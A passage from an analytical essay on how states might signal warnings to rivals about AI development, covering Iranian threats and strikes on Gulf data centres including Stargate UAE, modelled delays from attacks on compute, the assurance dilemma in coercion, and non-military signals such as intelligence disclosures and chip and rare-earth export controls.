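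On 31 March Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force responsible for most of the country's missiles and drones, threatened the wider industry by naming 18 companies as targets. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists them as Nvidia, Intel, Cisco, Dell, HP, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, IBM, Oracle, Palantir, Tesla, Boeing, GE, JP Morgan and two companies from the UAE, Spire Solution and G42. The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of designing and tracking assassinations and told their employees to stay away from work. Quartz reported that it held the companies partly responsible for the killing of Khamenei and of its own commander, Mohammad Pakpour.

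Amazon was not on the list, but its site in Bahrain was damaged the next day, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Jerusalem Post. On 2 April the IRGC said it had hit Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain* quotes the IRGC calling the Bahrain attack the "first practical warning" to an enemy that had ignored its earlier ones. The IRGC threatened to punish the listed companies much more severely if the assassinations continued.

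Dubai's media office denied the Oracle strike the same day, and bne IntelliNews could not verify either claim (*IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Later accounts still disagree. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point treats the damage to Oracle as fact and puts Amazon on the list of 18.

Of Iran's actions against the industry, the April strike on Bahrain came closest to a demonstration strike. It was limited, and the IRGC tied it to a demand and threatened worse to come. But the IRGC made its message confusing. It called the strike its first warning although it had claimed an attack on the same site in March. It also punished a company it had left off its latest list, and one of the two strikes it announced may never have happened. The strike harmed companies and their customers, although the demand was aimed at the American and Israeli governments.

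Intel told Quartz that it had responded by taking steps to protect its employees and sites in the region, while Microsoft, Google and JP Morgan gave no statement. At about the same time, Trump said that American war aims were "nearing completion", according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives "nearing completion"* (2026). There is no public evidence that the attacks on data centres changed Washington's choice of targets or hastened the ceasefire a week later.

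Iran was already at war with the United States, blamed American technology for helping to kill its leaders, and could reach these data centres. It did not object to what any company's models could do or ask anyone to stop training one. The strikes are good evidence of how exposed data centres are and how companies respond to an attack, but much weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to a peacetime strike over AI.

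### The threat to Stargate

On 3 April an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video threatening to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI campus near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to run. According to The Next Web, this was the first time the IRGC had singled out a particular installation for destruction. The threat was conditional on Trump carrying out his own threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

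Trump had made part of that threat on 21 March, when he gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, or lose its energy infrastructure. He then postponed the attack twice, and the second postponement, on 26 March, was for ten days. The video appeared just before his latest deadline expired.

As a message, the video was much clearer than the strikes on Amazon. Iran named the building and the act that would trigger an attack, and a month of strikes in the Gulf made the threat easy to believe. The video also included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters, so Iran could hardly have been bluffing about knowing it.

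Iran and the United States agreed to their ceasefire on 8 April, and Xinhua's timeline records no American attack on power plants before then. Iran could claim to have deterred an attack, but Trump had been postponing it since before the video, and the ceasefire removed the immediate reason for it. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026), published the day after the ceasefire, still treated the campus as a potential target.

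The threat came closer to being tested in July. On 20 July the United States struck sites at Darkhoveyn, a nuclear power plant that Iran was building. Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the IRGC said the next day it had retaliated with cruise missiles against Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. The IRGC had already claimed to have destroyed Amazon's centre there in April. Nobody independently confirmed the new claim, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported no mention of it on AWS's status page. The IRGC did not claim to have hit Stargate. Iran could argue that its condition had still not been met, because an unfinished plant supplies no electricity, but a sceptic could fairly conclude that Iran had chosen an easier target.

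The attacks' lasting effect was on construction plans. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE is quietly redesigning the 5-gigawatt project of which Stargate is the first phase. It had planned a single campus but will now probably spread the data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Stargate is likely to go ahead with extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported good progress.

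Iran's threats and attacks therefore led the UAE to make its AI industry harder to threaten, but the industry continued. A state that threatened an American or Chinese data centre over AI should expect a similar response. The added protection might also frighten the state that made the threat, which could wonder whether the data centre's owner was preparing a bid for dominance.

The Modern War Institute essay points out that most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A sender looking for a limited strike might therefore be drawn to a campus that its rival's companies run abroad, such as Stargate, to avoid attacking the rival's own territory. But the host country would suffer the attack without controlling the AI programme, and if it was an ally of the rival, the sender might end up in a dispute with both countries.

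### How much time an attack would buy

A demonstration strike persuades the receiver only if the larger attack it threatens would badly damage the receiver's AI programme. A quantitative model of attacks on compute, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives some idea of the possible damage. The model starts with forecasts of how much computing power the United States and China will have and how quickly better software will let them do more with it. It then removes part of one country's computing power and calculates how much longer that country would take to reach a given level of AI, up to superintelligence. The scenarios vary the share destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip production, whether it attacks once or repeatedly, and whether the victim pools its remaining computing power.

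Destroying between half and nine-tenths of a country's existing computing power delays its AI development only slightly, because each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's. Attacks on chip production can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they come early, because by the time a government has clear evidence of dangerous AI, its rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. Combining the two kinds of attack makes the effect last longer, and continuing to destroy new data centres as they open works best.

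Overall, the author suggests thinking of such attacks as causing a delay of roughly one to five years. The delay was at most three years in every scenario where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Even these delays would require hitting several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country.

The victim can also recover by concentrating its computing power. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving computing power to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for AI research. This nearly offsets the losses from the combined attack on data centres and chip production. After a lighter attack on chip production alone, the leading company can end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

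Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 units of computing power and its leading company holds 25, of which it uses 16 for research. An attacker destroys half of the country's computing power. The government then gives the company nine-tenths of the remaining 50 units, so it has 45 for research, almost three times as many as before. The attacker would have to destroy more than four-fifths of the country's computing power to keep the company from having more for research than it had before the attack. Only the nine-tenths share comes from the model, and the example ignores later growth, but it shows why a small strike could speed up the programme that the attacker wanted to stop.

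Two of the model's assumptions may understate the effect of attacks. It covers only computing power, so it leaves out harm to a programme's staff or electricity supply. It also assumes that the victim keeps building as fast as before, although investors and insurers may refuse to back sites that are likely to be bombed. The Next Web quotes an analyst who asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy. The author answers that a government might pay instead if it thought the data centres important enough. The UAE's willingness to redesign its campus around air defences and bunkers gives this some support.

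Repairs in Bahrain and the UAE have been slow, which seems to contradict the model, but that region is at war. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and since the strikes it has announced billions of dollars' worth of new data centres in the United States. Its customers in the Gulf lost a great deal, but the company kept growing. An attack on one site would probably do similar local damage while the national AI programme kept growing.

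All this weakens the threat that a demonstration strike depends on. A receiver that believed the model would expect the sender's worst attack on its data centres to set it back a few years, and might accept that delay if it thought superintelligence would decide the contest. It would worry more about the war that came with the attack, which the sender would have just as much reason to fear. The delay might still be useful if the two governments used it to negotiate, but the model's author expects an attack to make the victim less generous and less willing to accept monitoring.

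China is more likely than the United States to want to send such a message, but it is in a worse position to do so. The author judges that an effective Chinese attack on American AI would be almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more targets with forces less able to reach them. An attack would also damage China's own AI programme, which relies on many of the same chips. An American strike on Chinese AI would be very difficult but more feasible, though the United States has less need to strike because it is ahead.

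## Keeping a warning from starting the war

*Escalation* is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict. CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy* distinguishes horizontal escalation, in which a conflict spreads to new places, from vertical escalation, in which one side picks more sensitive targets or more destructive weapons. A state that warns a rival about AI wants neither, but it must still do something the rival cannot ignore.

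People who call a signal non-escalatory can mean different things. The act may do no damage, as when a government moves its hospitals off the receiver's cloud services. It may do damage that the receiver can absorb without hitting back. Or it may leave the receiver a way to respond without fighting or looking beaten. A signal can fit one of these meanings but not another. A public ultimatum does no damage, but it may leave the receiver's leader unable to back down without looking beaten. Israel's raid on al-Kibar destroyed a reactor, yet Assad could still pretend that nothing had happened.

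Much of what makes a warning believable also makes it dangerous. Publicity makes it harder for the receiver's leader to comply, while a military move or a penalty for backing down makes the sender more ready to fight.

No signal can be fully credible and carry no danger, but a sender can give up some features more easily than others. Publicity is probably the easiest to drop, because a state can make a sacrifice that the receiver's intelligence agencies will see but its voters will not. A commitment that ties the sender's hands is harder to give up. But it is dangerous only if the receiver refuses to comply, so making compliance easier and safer reduces the danger without weakening the threat.

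### The other half of a threat

Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" can stop someone only if it implies "And if you stop I won't", since a person who expects to be shot either way has little reason to stop. The promise to hold back is an *assurance*. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes it from ordinary reassurance, in which a state tries to look harmless. A state making a threat wants the other side to believe both that it will attack if its demand is refused and that it will not attack if the demand is met.

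Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a receiver has to judge both how likely the sender is to punish refusal and how likely it is to stop making demands after compliance. In the earlier example on public warnings, the receiver would lose 40 by halting its programme and 100 in a war. Suppose it puts the chance of war at 70 percent if it continues and 10 percent if it halts. Its expected loss is 70 if it continues and 50 if it halts, including the 40 for the programme, so it halts. The sender then tries to strengthen its threat by moving forces close to the data centres. The receiver now puts the chance of war at 90 percent if it continues, but also at 60 percent if it halts, because the forces look like preparations for an attack that will come anyway. Its expected loss is now 90 if it continues and 100 if it halts, so it continues.

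The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the *assurance dilemma*. When a state makes its threat more credible, it makes its promise not to punish a target that complies less credible. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a 2025 book on coercion, Pauly cites three counts that put the success rate of American threats between 18 and 31 percent. The United States is so powerful that weak threats probably don't explain the failures. Pauly thinks its targets often expect it to punish them whatever they do.

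Cebul and his co-authors make a similar argument about power. A stronger state's threats are more credible because it is more likely to win a war, but its promises are less credible because it can come back with new demands. They tested this in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers. The survey varied which side was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or gone on to press for more. Respondents found China's threats more believable and its promises less believable when it was stronger. They found its promises more believable when it had kept the earlier deal, and they were readier to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise. These were ordinary citizens imagining a crisis,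 so the size of the effects is a poor guide to how strongly presidents would react, but presidents would plausibly react in the same direction.

If the result holds for governments, China would have some advantage in sending a warning about AI. Because China is behind, Washington has less reason to fear further demands, though also less reason to fear the threat itself. China would have more reason to fear an American threat, but also more reason to expect further demands.

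Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), find that a threat needs an accompanying assurance only when war would break out without one, because power is shifting or because the two sides put too little value on a compromise. A demand to halt an AI programme shifts power almost by definition, since the state that complies gives up part of its lead and is less able to resist the next demand. Their article also discusses false assurances, including Hitler's over the Sudetenland. In 1938 he called that region of Czechoslovakia his last territorial demand in Europe, and within six months of getting it he had occupied Prague.

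In the Korean War, Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning failed, but so did American attempts to keep China out. Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, argues that Mao took the American crossing of the 38th parallel as proof of aggressive aims and dismissed later promises of restraint. A clearer American threat would not have changed his view.

Pauly's main evidence comes from efforts to stop states building nuclear weapons, which are about the closest historical parallel to an AI warning. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein concluded that compliance would never end the sanctions on Iraq, and told advisers that the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Libya gave up its programme in 2003, soon after the American invasion of Iraq, but according to Pauly the invasion made Muammar Qaddafi more suspicious that the United States and Britain would disarm Libya and attack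 it anyway. He agreed to a deal only after they had worked hard to convince him otherwise. Eight years later their aircraft helped to overthrow him. Other governments almost certainly noticed that giving up the programme had not protected him, although Iran still signed a nuclear agreement in 2015.

### Two missile attacks with notice

Iran has twice fired missiles at an American base after giving warning, and neither attack immediately led to a larger war. These attacks are the best recent evidence on whether a state can use force and keep it limited.

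On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, in Baghdad. Five days later Iran attacked Al-Asad, an airbase in Iraq with about 2,000 American troops. The National reports that Iraq's government received a warning and that soldiers had hours to move people and aircraft. American intelligence had also watched Iran fuel its missiles. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, sent away about 1,000 troops and nearly all the aircraft. According to CBS News' *Who would live and who would die*, McKenzie waited to move them until Iran had downloaded its last commercial satellite photographs of the day, so that Iran could not adjust its aim.

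Iran fired 16 missiles, and 11 hit the base. Each carried a warhead of more than 1,000 pounds, and some of the troops sheltered in bunkers designed to withstand 60-pound warheads. The missiles killed nobody. President Trump said that "no Americans were harmed" and that the damage was minimal (RFE/RL, 2020), and he did not retaliate. The Pentagon then raised its injury figures repeatedly, and *'Emotions and Chaos'* (2020), a Military.com report, gives a final total of 110 troops with mild traumatic brain injuries. Within hours of the attack, Iranian air defences on alert for an American response mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

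Iran later said that it had aimed to avoid killing anyone. McKenzie believed that Iran had expected to kill Americans and destroy aircraft, and he estimated that without the evacuation the attack would have killed or wounded 100 to 150 people. Both governments had reasons to favor their own accounts, though the notice to Iraq fits Iran's. Either way, luck mattered a great deal. If each of the 11 missiles had only an independent 5 percent chance of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death was about 43 percent. McKenzie told CBS News' *Inside the attack that almost sent the U.S. to war with Iran* that there was a plan to retaliate if Americans died, so whether the attack led to war depended partly on how well some old bunkers held up.

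Iran left less to chance when it attacked Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar, on 23 June 2025, after American bombers had hit its nuclear sites. It fired one missile for each bomb the Americans had dropped, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). It had told Qatar beforehand, and Qatar had closed its airspace. Trump said (The Washington Times, 2025) that the Iranians had also asked whether one o'clock would suit, but that is only his account. The Americans had moved their aircraft out and had air defences ready. By Trump's count, they intercepted 13 of 14 missiles and let the other go because it posed no threat.

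Trump called Iran's missile attack on the air base in Qatar a "very weak response" and thanked Iran for the early notice (Michigan Public (2025)). Iran's Supreme National Security Council said its missiles had "smashed" the base. A ceasefire followed quickly. One missile had in fact destroyed a dome housing a $15 million communications terminal, as Gambrell (2025) reported from satellite images in *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*. The Pentagon acknowledged the hit only on 11 July, after the Associated Press had published the images.

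Both attacks did damage that the United States could absorb and left both governments able to claim success. A warning about AI would be harder to carry out this way. Iran was retaliating and did not make the end of the exchange depend on any American concession, so Trump only had to do nothing for both sides to call the matter settled. A state that wants a rival to halt its AI programme would be striking first and demanding a major concession. If the rival did nothing, the signal would have failed, and if it answered with a measured strike of its own, the two sides would be even and the programme would continue.

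### What the restraint cost Iran

Eight months after Al Udeid, the United States and Israel attacked Iran on a much larger scale. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) notes that some observers had mistaken Iran's careful responses in 2024 and 2025 for hesitation or lack of capability. The war had several causes, so it would be an overstatement to blame it on Iran's restraint. But the missiles at Al Udeid did not persuade U.S. leaders that another attack would have severe consequences. If a signal is mild enough for the receiver to dismiss, it may not change what the receiver does next.

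Iran then abandoned calibrated retaliation, in CSIS's view because it now feared for the regime's survival and wanted to deter future attacks. It hit nine countries within a day. The first attacks on American bases killed three service members and wounded five (The Soufan Center's *Iran's Asymmetric Escalation After Khamenei* (2026)). Iran attacked radars first, and by the end of August more than 115 strikes had damaged 26 sites that housed American forces or equipment, according to an Associated Press investigation in Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026).

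Chatham House thinks Iran's earlier restraint was deliberate, and that Iran used it to learn how American and Israeli missile defences worked. If small attacks can also serve as rehearsals, the target of a limited strike meant as a warning has reason to treat it as preparation for something bigger.

The same history shows that a state weakens its assurances when it attacks during negotiations. The attacks of June 2025 interrupted nuclear talks, and the attack of February 2026 came one day after a round in Geneva ended without agreement. Vinjamuri (2026), in *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy*, notes that Trump then called for regime change. A government facing that demand has little to gain by giving up uranium. In July, after months of bombing, Chatham House judged that Iran's red lines were much the same as before the war, except that Iran had added control of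 the Strait of Hormuz.

### Secrecy that both sides keep

Whatever the reason, the Pentagon's weeks of silence about the dome were convenient for everyone. The political scientist Austin Carson has argued that rivals sometimes hide parts of a conflict together because each wants to keep it small. The United States knew that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting in the Korean War and kept the secret for about half a century, according to Lawfare's review of Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018).

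The enemy usually knows about a covert action, and the secrecy mostly keeps it from the public (Preble). Hawks at home cannot demand a response to something they have not heard about. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a rival can also take the effort to hide the action as a sign that it will remain limited. If the rival finds out and says nothing, its silence suggests that it does not want a bigger fight either.

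A state could deliver a warning about AI by entering the network of a laboratory in another country, leaving everything running and telling only that country's government. The country's president could then restrict the laboratory for unstated security reasons, without revealing that a foreign state had asked. States seem to make private threats partly for this reason. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites work by Kurizaki finding that they do so to avoid arousing the threatened state's public.

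Keeping a warning secret has two drawbacks. First, a leader who threatens in secret can back down in secret, so the sender needs some other proof of resolve, such as preparations that the receiver's spies can see. Second, secrets about AI companies may not last. A listed company may have to tell investors about a serious breach, and its engineers talk to people at other laboratories. Commercial satellites found the missing dome within days. Governments kept the Soviet pilots secret because most of the witnesses were soldiers.

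### Can the leader promise not to use its lead?

Instead of halting, a receiver that believes the warning could keep developing AI and try to convince the sender that it will never use AI to destroy other states. Patell and Guest call this *restraint* and examine how the United States might make such a promise credible even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

Both reasons they give for thinking that AI worsens the commitment problem apply here. Because of the *power shift problem*, a fine or trade embargo that would hurt a state now might be trivial once powerful AI had made it far richer and stronger. The *type shift problem* is that leaders may be replaced or change their minds.

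These problems make some of the cost mechanisms fail completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive leader would gain 200 from dominating its rivals, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 50 in a preventive war. The restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 50 to avoid that war, while the aggressive leader would accept up to 250 because it could then also dominate its rivals. Sunk costs therefore fail as signals, because the aggressive leader will accept any that the restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

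Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is enormous. With a penalty of 210, even the aggressive leader would keep the promise, and the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced. With a penalty of 100, the aggressive leader would break the promise and still be 100 ahead. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and a dominant state would have little to fear from foreign disapproval.

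They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make trampling impossible instead of only discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design devastating weapons, or that refuse to, no matter who asks. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check every known system and be confident that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless research system might help invent something that ends up in a weapon, or help build a successor without these limits.

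For the near term the paper suggests a package of modest steps. The United States could

- keep up regular talks with its rivals, which would also show whether they believe its promises
- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave
- appoint officials with a record of restraint, and require audits if anyone removes a model's safeguards
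- bar the Pentagon from using its power to hide details of its most secret programmes from most of Congress when the weapons derive from AI
- require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, including a covert one.

The wording of any new rules would matter. An earlier war powers bill, which never passed, covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that last more than a week. It would not have covered an attack that machines carried out in an afternoon. New rules on AI weapons could also convince a nervous rival that such weapons were on the way.

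A later president or Congress could undo most of these steps, but the more speculative ideas are meant to survive a change of president. Under an *escrow* arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This is a reducible cost, since the United States loses nothing as long as it keeps its promise. But a country with powerful AI might not mind losing the chips, or might take them back by force.

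*Active shields* are weapons with built-in limits on attack. One might fire only after an enemy had attacked its owner, or a missile might disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. Such weapons would have to make up a large share of the arsenal to reassure anyone, and both sides would have reason to fool the sensors. The airspace rule is more promising, because it is easier to detect where a missile is than who started a war.

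Under *automatic degradation*, an American first strike would make the United States lose something valuable at home, such as power to its military data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Patell and Guest admit that none of this would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. A rival with doubts would need less reassurance and might also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise that held for a few years could be enough to prevent a war. This makes the near-term package more valuable than its parts seem individually. Chips held abroad seem the most useful of the bolder ideas, because the technology exists and a rival could count them.

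### What the sender has to promise

The state sending the warning faces the same difficulty. If the United States halted its AI research because China demanded it, and China carried on, China would soon hold the kind of lead it had called intolerable. The receiver would lose by complying even if the sender never attacked. In the earlier example, the receiver loses 40 by halting. If it also expects to lose 50 from being overtaken by the sender, its total loss from halting is 90, not counting the risk of war.

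Besides making believable promises about the attack itself, the sender must therefore convince the receiver that it will not make further demands or use the pause to win the race. Only a halt in the sender's own programme that the receiver can check would do much to make the last promise believable. Patell and Guest leave open how two states might bind themselves jointly, though they expect that a joint agreement could include stronger measures than either state could take alone.

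Pauly's three remedies for the assurance dilemma carry over fairly well to the other promises. The first is to separate demands, so that meeting one brings some relief. South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear programme if sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. China should likewise keep a warning about automated research separate from its demands over Taiwan and chip exports, and say that it is doing so.

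A sender can also reassure its target by controlling *spoilers*, others who could inflict the punishment even after a deal. Washington would want to know that Chinese military hackers would stop when their leaders told them to. If the United States were the sender, Beijing would ask whether Congress might impose new chip controls even though China had just complied.

Pauly also recommends telling the target what the sender already knows, because governments fear that a concession will expose secrets and invite new threats. During the talks with Libya, the United States and Britain privately shared intelligence on its nuclear purchases to show Qaddafi that admitting to them would reveal little. A sender could likewise share what it knows about an AI laboratory, at some risk to its sources.

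A demonstration strike would make all of these promises harder to believe. In his research on terrorism, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that people tend to infer extreme aims from extreme methods. A government that had just lost a data centre would probably not believe that its attacker wanted only a pause in one kind of research. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. A sender that cannot make that commitment could still promise to leave everything below its threshold alone, and would be more believable if it had never attacked anything.

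If the receiver pauses its research but keeps its chips, staff and models, it can resume as soon as it catches the sender cheating. This protection does not depend on the sender's honesty, and it makes a halt much easier to accept. But the sender gains less from such a halt, because a programme that can restart in a week could still cross the threshold a few months later, and the sender would again have to decide whether to fight.

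## Signals short of force that a state could send now

By sending signals before a crisis, a government can learn a good deal about how its rival receives warnings. Washington has published intelligence about Chinese AI companies, and the United States and China have each cut off supplies that the other's industry needs. No state has halted its own AI programme as a message to another, although OpenAI has twice stopped training for its own reasons. None of these measures destroys anything, so leaders approve them more readily than a strike, but they are easy to misread because governments and companies do similar things for ordinary commercial reasons.

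### Publishing what the sender knows

When a government publishes secret intelligence, its rival will look for the source and close it off, whether or not the government later acts. The government will also look foolish or dishonest if the claim turns out to be wrong. These consequences are good reasons to believe the claim, but poor evidence of what the government will do about it, since a state that would never fight can publish as easily as one that would.

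The United States tried to deter Russia from invading Ukraine by revealing, on a large scale, what it knew of Russian plans. In November 2021 President Joe Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to say that Washington knew about the preparations and would respond. In December officials described to reporters a plan for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January they said Russia had sent operatives to fake an attack on its own proxies, and in early February they said it planned to film a staged atrocity with actors and corpses. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that President Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv. Russian troops crossed the border six days later and headed for Kyiv.

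The central American claims about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine were right, but they did not deter Putin. He learned that Washington knew his plans, but he already had a fair idea of how it would respond, because Biden had said in December that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine. That left sanctions and weapons for Ukraine, which Putin evidently thought Russia could withstand. Russian officials called the warnings hysteria. Several newspapers had reported 16 February as the likely invasion date, and when the day passed quietly, a foreign ministry spokeswoman mocked them.

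The disclosures had more effect on other audiences. They made it harder for Russia to convince people of its pretext for invading, and they helped allied governments agree on sanctions within days. But French and German officials had doubted until very late that Russia would invade, Ukraine's president had complained that the warnings were spreading panic, and many people remembered the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

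A government could learn more from a disclosure about AI than Putin learned from Washington's disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine, because he already knew his own plans, while a president may not know what a private laboratory is doing. If Beijing shared good evidence that an American company had handed its research over to AI systems, Washington could send officials to check, and might be as alarmed as Beijing by what they found. A private message would work as well as a public one.

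So far Washington has used disclosures about AI for a narrower complaint. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of large-scale *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies spread millions of requests across accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection. They alleged that Moonshot alone had drawn on 18 American models, and said that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. The advisory also listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

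China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a normal technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said it was willing to talk. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

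The agencies were mainly telling American companies what to look for, so the advisory is only a partial test of whether publishing intelligence changes Chinese behaviour. But it followed a long run of similar accusations. Just Security traces them to 2024, when Microsoft researchers noticed people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made public accusations when the White House made its own in April 2026. One of the 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used was Anthropic's Fable 5, which was still new in June. If the allegation is true, the earlier disclosures had not stopped the practice.

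Beijing is most likely to misread a disclosure as a commercial move. That reading was largely correct for the American accusations about distillation. In July, after American officials raised the possibility of sanctions, Beijing told Washington to stop politicising technology (China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026)). Beijing would see a later American disclosure about automated research as another such accusation. Washington could set it apart by asking for nothing that would help American companies, and by also publishing the problems it had found in their laboratories.

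### Restricting chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls impose an installment cost on the United States, because American companies lose sales every year they last. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, took a charge of about $4.5 billion after Washington stopped sales of one model, the H20, in April 2025.

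Washington gave two explanations for the export controls. The Commerce Department said China was using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. But three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in some technologies America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Beijing took Sullivan's speech as the real explanation. It accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance and complained to the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China.

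Beijing had good reason to read the controls this way, because they also benefit the state that imposes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls cost American companies 20 a year, and that slowing the rival is worth 30 a year to any state that wants to stay ahead. A state that only wanted to win the race would gain 10, so it would impose the same controls as a state that feared for its survival, and the receiver could not tell which one it faced. A frightened state could show the difference by also limiting its own companies' chips, which a state that wanted to win would refuse to do.

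Washington made the message harder to read by reversing its policy. Within a few months it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said the company could also sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing could reasonably conclude that a government willing to sell exceptions did not think its survival depended on the rule. Washington reversed itself again around the time of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, when it imposed new curbs.

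Washington's treatment of AI models has been just as erratic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended both for all users the next day. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Still, the episode showed that Washington can make an American company withdraw its best products within a day, which bears on whether it could order a halt.

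The controls have had mixed effects on Chinese AI. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, concluded that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of computing power harder to get. Lower spending also puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese laboratories have still stayed close behind, which Chan attributes to more efficient designs, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation.

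The controls also gave Beijing a strong reason to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese designers had 41 percent, about half of it from Huawei. Production is the weak point because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chips and must use older ones that waste much of their output. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of one of these advanced machines, although commercial use is probably years away. Chan still supports selective controls but thinks that these particular controls may speed up China's chip industry in the long run.

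Washington has therefore used up some of its leverage without getting a clear warning across. Chan also argues that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly for factories, hospitals and public services, and are not trying to reach AGI. If so, a chip ban meant as an objection to superintelligence would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

### Restricting rare earths

Manufacturers need rare earth metals for strong magnets and, in small amounts, for chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry extended existing export controls to five more of these metals and, from December, to many goods made abroad with Chinese material. Officials would review applications case by case if the material was for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. This made concern about AI more explicit than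 it is in most trade measures.

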